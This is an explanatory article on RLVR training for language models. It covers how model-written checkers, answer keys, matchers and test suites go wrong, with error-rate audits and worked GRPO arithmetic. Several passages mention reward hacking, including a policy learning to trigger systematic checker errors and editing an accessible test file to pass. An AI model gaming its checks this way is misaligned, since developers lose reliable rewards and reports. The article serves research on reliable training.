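# Model-written checkers and wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning for language models

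## Rewards from checks, and how a check can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by trial and error on tasks whose outcome a computer can check. It is used after the model has learned to predict text and usually after it has imitated some worked examples. The model in training, called the policy, attempts each task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A checker, a program that returns pass or fail, gives every rollout a reward, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the rewarded rollouts more likely and the others less likely. RLVR doesn't require written solutions for the model to copy, but someone has to supply the checker, and the policy learns whatever the checker rewards.

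### Origins, and the case for programs

The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in *Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Such recipes had relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and its scores become the reward. Tülu 3 kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and instructions with constraints that code can test. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K, where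 it had little room to improve.

The method became famous a few months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models, R1-Zero, skipped the imitation stage and learned from rule-based rewards alone. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3's small RLVR stage as a precursor of such reasoning models, but DeepSeek's scale was new. The company sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps, producing more than five million rollouts, far more than people could grade by hand.

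DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. In its experience, large-scale training led to reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without doing what the designers wanted. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy also takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still used reward models for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can grade the result. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

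*Tulu 3* also found that verifiable rewards worked better, and gave less noisy results, without a reward model's scores added to them. That test used only GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, which is about as easy for a program to check as a task can be. The paper also reports overoptimisation (pushing a reward past the point where it tracks what the developers wanted) on the instruction prompts, whose rewards came from code. The preference for programs therefore depends partly on the programs being right, which is a fair assumption for a few thousand school problems with human-written answers but a shakier one for checks written by a model.

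### From rewards to learning

Most RLVR work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where, as it happens, the rewards still came from a learned reward model. Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do on a task. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

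A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update pushes each rollout's probability up or down in proportion to A.

Suppose the policy makes 8 rollouts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. These values sum to zero over the group, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding. The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by 8. Software that divides by 7 gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the things that affect the estimate.

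*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage of a correct rollout simplifies to the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. The advantage is therefore larger when fewer rollouts are correct, and a single success among 8 gets the square root of 7, about +2.65. The paper is concerned with lucky guesses, but the arithmetic is the same when the single 1 is a checker error. If all 8 rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets the largest positive advantage possible in a group of 8. Likewise, if all 8 are correct and the checker rejects one, that rollout gets −2.65.

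A group whose rewards are all equal gives no signal, because every r equals the mean and every numerator is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, software either adds a small constant to the denominator or sets the advantages to zero. Such groups are common. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the rewards in a group of 8 are all equal with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, but at p = 0.01 the same formula gives only about 8%. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) therefore keeps sampling until it has filled each batch with prompts whose rollouts differ in reward. A check so broken that it fails every rollout wastes computation and the model learns nothing from it, but the model does learn from a check that errs on only some rollouts.

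### Why models now write tasks and checks

Tasks with a trustworthy human-made check are scarce. The GSM8K and MATH training sets hold about 7,500 problems each. For R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gathered about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Some of the logic problems were synthetic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes obtaining verifiable answers at scale as labour-intensive. The shortage is worse for agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a file system. An agent needs a simulated setting to act in, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that building these settings by hand takes heavy resources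 and covers few scenarios. Researchers have therefore turned to synthetic verifiable environments, each of which packages a generated task with the setting it runs in and the check that scores it.

Sometimes tasks exist but their checks are missing. While preparing example solutions for R1 to imitate before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites whose original tests are not public. It prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate test inputs, including large and adversarial ones meant to make slow solutions time out. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and from the rest it selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

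That filter works because contest sites have archives of human programs already known to be right or wrong. A new task written by a model has no such archive. At best it comes with a reference solution, which the designers assume is correct and use to build or test the check, and often the same model wrote that solution too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rate or Fate?* that in harder domains, especially coding, tests are sparse and increasingly model-generated.

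### What a check compares a rollout with

For a question with a short answer, the ground truth is an answer key, the stored answer that the task treats as correct. A matcher is the rule for deciding whether a rollout's answer equals the key. In Tülu 3, the GSM8K matcher takes the last number in the response and compares it with the key. DeepSeek's matcher for R1 had to handle expressions and equations as well as numbers, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

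For code, the ground truth is a test suite. The checker runs the rollout's program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, or, for a bug fix, runs the project's tests on the repaired code. R1's training data included about 8,000 such repairs from real GitHub issues. A test suite can catch errors, but a program that passes may still be wrong, because the suite covers only finitely many inputs.

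The ground truth for an agent's task is usually a function that inspects the state of the environment after the agent finishes. If the task is to move a meeting to Thursday, the function opens the simulated calendar and looks for one event with the right title on the right day. Whoever writes the function has to foresee every acceptable end state, and also unacceptable side effects such as deleting somebody else's meeting to make room. Tülu 3 checks constraints in a similar but simpler way, applying one small function per type of constraint to the text of the response.

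The alternative to all of these is a learned judge, a language model prompted or trained to read a rollout and decide whether it succeeded. DeepSeek used one to select some of R1's later training examples, giving DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the response and asking whether the response was correct.

### Counting the errors

A check can accept a wrong rollout, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Here is an invented example of a check on 100 rollouts, 40 of which are correct.

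| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Wrong rollouts | 6 (false positives) | 54 | 60 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct rollouts that the check accepts, here 30/40 = 0.75. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong rollouts that it rejects, here 54/60 = 0.90. Statisticians combine the two in Youden's index:

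J = TPR + TNR − 1

which gives 0.65 in the example. Put differently, J is the probability that a correct rollout gets the reward (0.75) minus the probability that a wrong one does (0.10). A perfect check has J = 1. A check with J = 0 rewards right and wrong equally often and carries no information, and one with J below 0 favours wrong rollouts. Rad and colleagues argue that the sign of J decides whether training improves the policy.

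Plain accuracy can make a useless check look informative. A check that rejects everything agrees with the truth on 60 of these 100 rollouts, but its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 1, so its J is 0.

J also leaves out the share of rollouts that are correct. If the same check is used on a harder task, where only 40 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, it accepts 30 of those and a tenth of the 960 wrong ones, which is 96. About three quarters of the rewards now go to wrong rollouts, though TPR, TNR and J are unchanged. J also treats all false positives alike, and all false negatives alike. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors affect correct or wrong rollouts by chance, whatever they contain. Systematic errors depend on the task or on some property of the rollout, such as its format or a keyword,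 so they recur, and a policy may learn to trigger them.

All of these counts depend on a true reward, the one a perfect check would give. Deciding what that is takes some judgement. If the designers care only about final answers, a right answer reached through broken reasoning is a success. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers also care about the reasoning, the same rollout is a false positive.

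### Where errors enter

Zhu and Kang trace wrong rewards to two sources, a wrong answer key and a flawed check of whether an answer is equivalent to it. A finer division is useful when test suites and agents are involved.

The answer key may be wrong. If the true answer is 12 and the key lists 21, every rollout that reaches 12 gets a 0, and any rollout that reaches 21 by mistake gets a 1. One bad entry can therefore cause both false negatives and false positives. On that task TPR is 0, so J cannot be above 0 however good the matcher is. A key may also be incomplete. Zhu and Kang found problems that had several valid answers but only one listed in the key, which causes only false negatives.

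The matcher can be wrong even when the key is right. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as strings. The rule that extracts the answer from the response can also fail. When testing models on MATH, Tülu 3's developers tried three extraction rules because models often ignored the requested format.

A test suite or an inspecting function can itself be faulty. Tests that skip edge cases accept programs that fail on them, and tests that require a detail the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message, reject correct programs. Zhu and Kang regard flaws in the checking program as often fixable engineering problems, and wrong annotations as the persistent bottleneck. This is reasonable for a matcher that serves a whole dataset, since one repair applies to every task. It is less convincing when a model has written a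 separate checker for each of ten thousand tasks, because each checker has to be right individually, just like each answer key.

Finally, the environment may make the task impossible. The instructions may mention a file that does not exist, a simulated service may return an error to every call, or the problem statement may contradict itself. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of formal-proof benchmarks that found statements with no possible proof. If the check is sound, an impossible task is only wasted, because every rollout gets 0 and the group gives no signal. With an unsound check, any reward on such a task is a false positive, and if just one rollout in 8 earns it, that rollout gets the full +2.65. The environment can also give the agent access to the checker, so that a policy that cannot do the task can still edit the test file. Gupta and Joshi count this access as a separate entry point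 for errors.

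## Wrong answer keys: where they come from and how common they are

Developers get answer keys in four main ways. They copy the answer from a published solution, have a model extract it from a longer text, use a stronger model's answer, or take the answer a model gives most often over many attempts. With any of these methods, the key can be wrong, list only one of several valid answers, or belong to a question with no good answer. Large datasets usually combine these methods, so a single dataset may contain all three kinds of fault.

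### From source to key

*Big-Math* (2025), a large public collection for RLVR, draws on GSM8K, MATH, Chinese school exercises, olympiad archives and a problem-solving forum. Many problems from these sources do not suit a short key. A policy can earn the reward on a multiple-choice question by guessing a letter, a proof has no final answer to compare, and a question in several parts may have a key for only one of them. The developers filtered for each of these types twice, once with hand-written text patterns and once with a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. These filters and a search for near-duplicates caught 233,907 problems, more than half of them from the Chinese school exercises. The text patterns marked 29,502 problems as proofs and Llama marked 40,413. For yes-or-no questions, the counts were 5,357 and 172. Given this much disagreement, some unsuitable questions probably got past both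 filters.

In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2026) started from less tidy material, 2.87 million raw questions, many from discussions on the forum Math StackExchange. They removed easy problems and those that overlapped with benchmarks. GPT-4o then discarded questions without a checkable answer and rewrote the rest so that each asked for a single number or expression. DeepSeek-R1 answered each remaining question three times, and a program extracted the final answers. The researchers kept a question only if all three answers were identical and matched the source's answer, if it gave one. About 95,000 questions survived, and the researchers added 8,000 from an earlier dataset.

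This rule should catch most careless mistakes, since three independent mistakes seldom produce the same wrong number. It can't catch a mistake that R1 makes every time, and where the source had no answer, the agreement among R1's own answers is the only evidence that the key is right. The rule also drops any question that R1 gets right only two times out of three, so it favours questions that R1 already answered consistently.

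Agreement on an answer also doesn't show that the question is stated correctly. He and colleagues print a sample problem that asks for a line integral around an ellipse and gives (0, 1) as the point where the vector field is undefined. According to the formulas in the same problem, that point is (1, 0). The key, 2π, is still right, because (1, 0) also lies inside the ellipse and the error doesn't affect the calculation. If a similar error had changed a number used in the calculation, the key would have been the answer to a different question.

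Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathClean*, sorted such flaws into types. They had a language model write flawed variants of GSM8K and MATH problems, which graduate students then checked. Some questions are ambiguous, lack a condition or a diagram, or contradict themselves. Others are unrealistic, like one that divides 64 students into groups of 32.5 and asks how many groups there will be. The division gives 1.97. If the key has 2, a policy earns reward for guessing how the writer rounded but none for pointing out the problem.

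MathClean also covers sound questions with wrong answers. Liang and colleagues class 52% of these as errors of logic, 38% as errors of computation and 10% as errors of expression. In one example, a model counts the triangles whose corners lie on a 5-by-5 grid of points. It correctly starts with the 2,300 ways to choose three points, then subtracts the triples that lie on a straight line. But it considers only the 5 rows, 5 columns and 2 long diagonals, which it adds up to 10 lines instead of 12, and it answers 2,200. Correcting the addition would give 2,180, which is still wrong because the shorter diagonals and steeper lines also contain triples. The right count is 2,148. A developer skimming the data would have no reason to suspect that 2,200 was a wrong key.

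The benchmark holds 2,000 sound and 2,000 flawed questions, and its answers are split equally too. This balance was chosen by design, so it can't be used to estimate how often synthetic problems are wrong. Liang and colleagues also repeat a claim that about half of the more than 14 million model-written problem-solution pairs in OpenMathInstruct are incorrect, but they give no reference, so the figure deserves little weight.

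### What audits of keys have found

R. Shao and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn from labels that were all wrong. They took questions from DeepScaleR, a public training set of mathematics problems, and replaced each key with an answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, that a matcher had rejected. In one of the more careful audits, Zhu and Kang drew 20 of these labels at random and found that 8 were correct. In some cases the original key had omitted a valid answer, and in others the matcher had rejected the key's own answer because it was in a different format.

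They then built a pipeline to remove such labels from the whole set.

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original key and looked for every valid answer.
2. The open-source matcher math-verify compared the supposedly wrong label with each of those answers.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that had survived this comparison, to catch equal answers in unlike formats.
4. The researchers read 100 random cases, wrote the judge's mistakes into its prompt, and repeated the judging with a fresh sample. In the final 100 they found no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

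The pipeline removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769, so the original set held roughly 15,300. If 16.4% were the true share of wrong labels, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more, as the first sample did, only about one time in a hundred. Either the first sample had unusually many wrong labels by chance or the pipeline missed some. Zhu and Kang give the share as "at least 16%".

GPT-5 Pro can be wrong too. Zhu and Kang argue that this does no harm here, because an extra wrong answer on its list could only make them throw out a label they might have kept, which makes the set smaller but doesn't contaminate it. The argument is sound, but only because they want every label in the set to be wrong. If a developer wanted correct keys, an error by GPT-5 Pro would go into the training data.

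GPT-5 Pro found an incomplete key for 9.0% of the items, which is the closest figure in the audit to an error rate for DeepScaleR. It counts keys that leave out a valid answer, so it is weak evidence of how many keys are plainly wrong. The rate across all of DeepScaleR is probably lower, because the sample contains only questions on which a matcher had rejected Qwen's answer, and an incomplete key makes such a rejection more likely.

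Human-written keys can be worse. Zhu and Kang studied real errors in BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions about databases, each paired with a query in the database language SQL that serves as the key. The checker runs the rollout's query and the key, then compares the results. Zhu and Kang took 600 random items from BIRD's training set and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. A third researcher was available to settle disagreements and was needed for only two items.

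Earlier studies of BIRD had also put the share of wrong annotations above half. Zhu and Kang attribute the errors to the ambiguity of everyday language and the fact that the right query depends on what the tables contain. The researchers who judged the items were also testing whether wrong annotations damage training, so independent confirmation is useful. Some limited confirmation comes from the company Arcwise, which had separately corrected 161 of 498 items (32.3%) in one of BIRD's evaluation sets. Two of the researchers inspected those corrections and agreed with them. The lower rate may reflect better data, a stricter idea of what counts as an error, or both. A faulty query doesn't always produce a wrong reward, because two different queries can return the same result on a particular database.

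Gupta and Joshi's survey reports two more error rates for material that people wrote or labelled. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong, and in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step judgements on mathematical solutions, about 20% of the labels are wrong.

Even specialists make errors when the problems are hard enough. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems, and its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, has acknowledged errors in some of them. Few people are qualified to check hard problems, and a benchmark of a few hundred problems can attract more scrutiny than a training set of a hundred thousand. The error rate an audit finds therefore depends on how carefully the auditors looked as well as on the data, and a training set with no reported errors may never have been audited.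 Whether people or models wrote the answer keys seems to matter less than whether anyone has solved the problems again to check them.

### When the key is right and the matcher is wrong

A correct rollout can also lose its reward when the answer key is right. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers used the reinforcement learning version of Big-Math, which has over 250,000 problems, and had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used matcher, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each rejected answer with the key. The researchers counted an answer as correct if both models accepted it, which was the case for 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%. They read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with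 the models on one. They didn't check the answers that the models had turned down, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

The judges also noticed three questions with wrong keys, but they weren't looking for them, so the three cases can't be used to estimate how common wrong keys are. The 38.5% mostly measures the matcher, because the judges could see the key. Zhu and Kang's 16.4% covers a different mix of errors, because their first step extended the key itself.

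The 38.5% is the share of rejected rollouts that are correct, which can differ widely from the false negative rate, the share of correct rollouts that the matcher rejects. In the invented table of the previous section, 10 of the 64 rejected rollouts were correct, or 16%, while the check rejected 25% of the correct ones. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million rollouts, of which Prime Verifier accepted at most about 775,000. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 wrongful rejections would imply a false negative rate of at least a tenth. Papers that use different measures may therefore report very different figures for similar matchers. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based matcher with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

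In the survey's other figures for mathematics, rule-based matchers have a precision of at least 0.99, so nearly every answer they accept is correct, and they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers, which suggests that how well a matcher works on school mathematics is a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere.

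Xu and colleagues found that language is the most common cause of false negatives, for instance when the key or the rollout's answer contains words as well as symbols. Formatting comes next, followed by notation, as when a key gives an interval and the rollout gives the equivalent inequality. The errors are systematic, and their rate varied by source, exceeding 50% for the Chinese school exercises. Xu and colleagues also judged every rollout during two training runs on 5,000 difficult questions. About 20% of rollouts were false negatives on average, and by the end 46.7% of questions in one run and 50.5% in the other had produced at least one. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between the matcher failures of eight rollouts on the same question, where 0 would mean that the failures were independent, though they add that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

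In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested matchers without a judge. Xin rewrote keys in ways that cannot change their mathematical value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, and submitted the results as answers, so any rejection was an error. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 keys and collected 307,420 verdicts from four matcher configurations. Sets and intervals are too rare in the real datasets to test, so 2,000 of the keys were synthetic. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

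| Matcher configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Without synthetic keys | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spacing and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade: exact text, then numerical value, then symbolic algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spacing and punctuation (93.0%) |
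| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spacing and punctuation (74.1%) |

The two settings of the math-verify software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Xin shows that most such failures happen because a matcher accepts an expression but rejects the same expression with a full stop after it, which is easy to fix once noticed. The usual explanation is that LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas, is hard to parse.

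The synthetic keys affect the results more than Xin acknowledges. Without them, the gap between the best and worst configurations shrinks from 41.3 points to 30.8, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser, although Xin describes the ordering as unchanged. The percentages show which forms of answer a matcher rejects, but they aren't false negative rates for any real policy, because a model doesn't add stray full stops or switch notation as often as the test does. How much those rejections matter depends on how often the policy writes in those forms.

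Xin also submitted answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three of the configurations rejected all of them. The cascade accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because its numerical stage treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. Its false positive rate over 1,287 such answers was 16.0%. A developer who tested the cascade on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, would never see the error.

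### Keys made by vote

When a question has no key, the policy's most common answer can serve as one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without using the answers. The policy produced 64 rollouts for each question, the most common final answer became the key, and the matcher gave a reward of 1 to rollouts that agreed with it. Training then used 32 of the rollouts. Voting needs no outside source, but when the policy's most common answer is wrong, the key is wrong too.

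On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's voted key was right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The rewards were more accurate than the key because the policy's wrong answers were scattered. On average, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the rollouts. When the key is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer gets a 0, just as it would under the right key. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

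Suppose 6 of the 64 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, 2 reach the right one, and the other 56 scatter over wrong answers that get fewer than 6 votes each. The voted key is then wrong. The 6 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 2 wrongly get 0, but the 56 rightly get 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If every question with a wrong key looked like this, and every question with a right key had perfect rewards, the overall share of right rewards would be 0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87.5%, or about 92%.

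But this accuracy makes the check look better than it is. In the example, the true positive rate is 0 because the check rejects both correct rollouts, and the true negative rate is 56/62, or 0.90, so J is about −0.10. On that question the check favours wrong rollouts, and GRPO would make the 6 matching ones more likely. J is much higher when all questions are pooled. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with 12.9% of its AIME rollouts correct, and most of these would fall on questions where the vote picks the right answer, so the same invented numbers give a pooled J of about 0.78. A voted key can therefore be a good check on average but harmful on nearly two thirds of the questions. The rise from 12.9% to 40.2% after training is consistent with the pooled value, though an average score can't show which questions got worse.

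*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can fail. In one, the policy's most common answer is wrong. In the other, a different answer happens to win in the sample. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 17% of the time, with the rest scattered. In 64 rollouts the right answer should appear about 13 times and the wrong one about 11, and chance will reverse the order in roughly one vote out of three. More rollouts would make this error less likely. If the wrong answer had 20% and the right one 17%, more rollouts would make the vote choose the wrong answer more consistently.

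How often the majority answer is wrong depends mainly on how hard the questions are for the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% (22 of 30) of AIME 2024 problems.

The scatter in the answers that protects the rewards also shrinks as training goes on. GRPO makes rollouts that match the voted key more likely, so on a question with a wrong key, a growing share of rollouts gives the wrong answer and is rewarded. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, the share of right rewards started at 92% and stayed above 75%, while the accuracy of the voted keys seldom exceeded 50%. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Its method tracks two quantities that need no true key, the share of rollouts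 that match the leading answer and how often the leading answer has changed over recent steps.

Neither quantity can show whether a stable leading answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a larger voted-key run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. The average reward in such a run measures how often the policy agrees with its own most common answer, so it rises as the policy converges on any answer, right or wrong.

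## Test suites written by models for coding tasks

A rollout on a coding task is usually rewarded only if its program passes every test in the suite. One bad test can therefore reject a correct program, while a wrong program passes only if no test catches its mistake. Adding tests makes wrong programs less likely to pass but correct programs more likely to be rejected.

Most methods for writing tests start from programming contests, which have precise problem statements and archives of accepted programs. The older public substitutes for the contests' private tests are weak. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS (2021) are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the tests in CodeContests (2022) have the right logic but run too slowly for the official tests. He, Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to build HardTests, a dataset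 of tests for 26,600 problems, at about 23 cents per problem.

### Writing the inputs

Suppose a problem describes a tree with n nodes and asks for the total length of all the paths to its root. A naive program that walks every path separately does work proportional to n times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program finishes in time on random inputs. Only a large tree shaped like a long chain makes it time out. A language model can't reliably type out a valid chain of that size, but it can write a short program that prints one. The HardTests pipeline uses both approaches:

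- The model types ten small inputs directly, imitating the samples in the problem statement.
- It writes a generator that draws random values within the problem's limits, and the pipeline runs this twenty times.
- If the answer falls into a few categories, such as "Yes" and "No", the model instead writes one generator per category, and the pipeline runs each ten times.
- It describes several flawed approaches, such as brute force, and writes generators for the cases where they would fail. Each of these also runs ten times.

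Each kind of input catches wrong programs that the others miss. If nearly all random inputs have the answer "Yes", a program that always prints "Yes" can pass. The model writes no input against a flawed approach it has not identified. Inputs typed directly by the model are too small to expose slow programs. This matters more when testing programs written by models, because 30.0% of the wrong ones in the HardTests evaluation failed by running out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs written by people.

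In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) have a model write two generators per problem, one for 80 regular inputs and one for 20 extreme ones. They return any error messages to the model so that it can fix its code, for at most three rounds. Two rounds were enough for about 80% of problems.

### Keeping impossible inputs out

A generator can produce an input that violates the problem's constraints. Correct programs can behave in any way on such an input, so a test built on it may reject them. HardTests and a similar dataset, CodeContests+, therefore have the model write a validator, a program that checks each input against the constraints.

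Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, print a case in which the validator wasn't enough. The problem gives the shape of a tree and, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all the other vertices. The task is to recover the lengths of the edges. The statement promises that the lengths are whole numbers of at least 1 and that the sums fit them. One generated test has eight vertices in a line, with these sums:

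32, 28, 22, 16, 16, 22, 28, 32

Moving from the first vertex to the second brings seven vertices closer by the length of the edge and takes one farther away by the same length, so the sum should fall by six times that length. It falls by 4, which would make the edge 2/3 long, but lengths must be whole numbers, so no valid tree fits. The model-written validator checked that the edges formed a tree and that every number was in range, but not that whole-number lengths could produce the sums. The reference solution, which apparently rounds its divisions, printed 0, 1, 3, 0, 3, 1, 0, and this became the expected output. Correct programs from the policy, Qwen3-32B, printed something else and failed.

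The same paper presents another test for this problem as an example of one that the reference solution corrected. It has six vertices in a line with the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12, 15. From the first vertex to the second, the sum should fall by four times the length of the edge between them. It falls by 3, so the edge would have to be 3/4 long, which makes this test impossible too. To catch such inputs, a validator would have to solve the problem and check that the solution reproduces the given sums, not just check formats and ranges.

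Invalid tests aren't rare. Zhang and colleagues generated about 200 tests for each of roughly 3,300 problems. Their validators rejected about 30% of the tests, but a manual check found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid. At that rate, an average training suite of about 40 tests would contain four invalid ones. If each of the four independently rejected one in ten correct programs, 34% of correct programs would lose their reward. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and real failures would cluster on particular problems, but the example shows how a modest share of invalid tests can reject many correct programs when a program must pass every test.

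Fu and colleagues filter inputs without a validator by running two accepted programs on each input and keeping it only if the outputs match. This removes many impossible inputs, because two correct programs often disagree on them. The filter fails when both programs go wrong in the same way. For example, two solutions to the tree problem that use the same formula and the same rounding would agree on the output with the zeros.

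### Producing the expected outputs

Expected outputs normally come from running a reference solution on the inputs. HardTests collects up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accepts the outputs when two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This step is fairly safe when an official judge has already accepted the solutions.

Model-written tests are riskier for newly invented problems, where the model also has to write the reference solution. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a model build such problems by recombining elements of existing ones. The model writes a solution and a test generator, and the pipeline keeps the problem only if the solution passes all the generated tests. The researchers evaluated this check on 300 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems that has real tests. Of the 160 solutions that passed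 the check, 90.62% also passed the real tests and the other 15 failed.

A solution that failed only because it was slow would still produce correct outputs, but one that computes a wrong value on any of the generated inputs has the same effect as a wrong answer key. The rate for invented problems could be higher than 15 in 160, since a published contest problem is at least known to be solvable and clearly stated.

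Many problems accept more than one output, such as any shortest route or a set in any order. GPT-4o judged that 25.4% of the HardTests problems needed a special checker, a function that decides whether two different outputs are equally good. Fu and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid solutions. The model also writes these checkers, and they are hard to get right. Fu and colleagues generated checkers for 700 such problems and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. At first, 334 checkers (48%) were valid. After the model reviewed and repaired its own code, 426 (61%) were.

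Nearly two in five of these problems still had no valid checker, and a pass rate may not detect every fault in the others. For example, if all 100 cases contain correct outputs, a checker that accepts everything scores 100%. Without a special checker, a program gets no reward for printing a valid answer that differs from the reference solution's. An answer key that lists only one of several correct answers has the same fault.

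The sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, can also change whether a program passes. Fu and colleagues ran Python solutions to 8,234 CodeContests problems against the public tests in two sandboxes. In Firejail, a common choice, 6,851 passed, compared with 7,058 in their own sandbox.

### Checking the suite with wrong programs

Running a test suite on correct programs can show that it rejects valid solutions, but not that it accepts wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a model write flawed programs for each problem, in nine separate attempts. They keep a program if it passes some of the existing tests and fails others, unless it fails the same tests as one they already have. The model then sees these programs and writes new tests meant to break them. For the tree problem, 12 flawed programs led to 75 new tests, which joined 177 existing ones. The validator removed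 two tests, and two more were dropped because every flawed program passed them. The researchers selected 40 of the remaining 248 to cover different kinds of failure.

The rule for keeping flawed programs excludes any program that passes all the existing tests, since such a program might be correct. But this also excludes the wrong programs that the old suite misses. To catch these, Zheng and colleagues ask for flawed solutions that ignore an edge case or make a wrong assumption, show the model the ones that still pass, and have it rewrite the test generator. Over 5,000 tasks, the average number of tests rose from 14.75 to 34.78. Test quality, as scored by a language model, rose from 72.91 to 81.36, but that score isn't a measured error rate.

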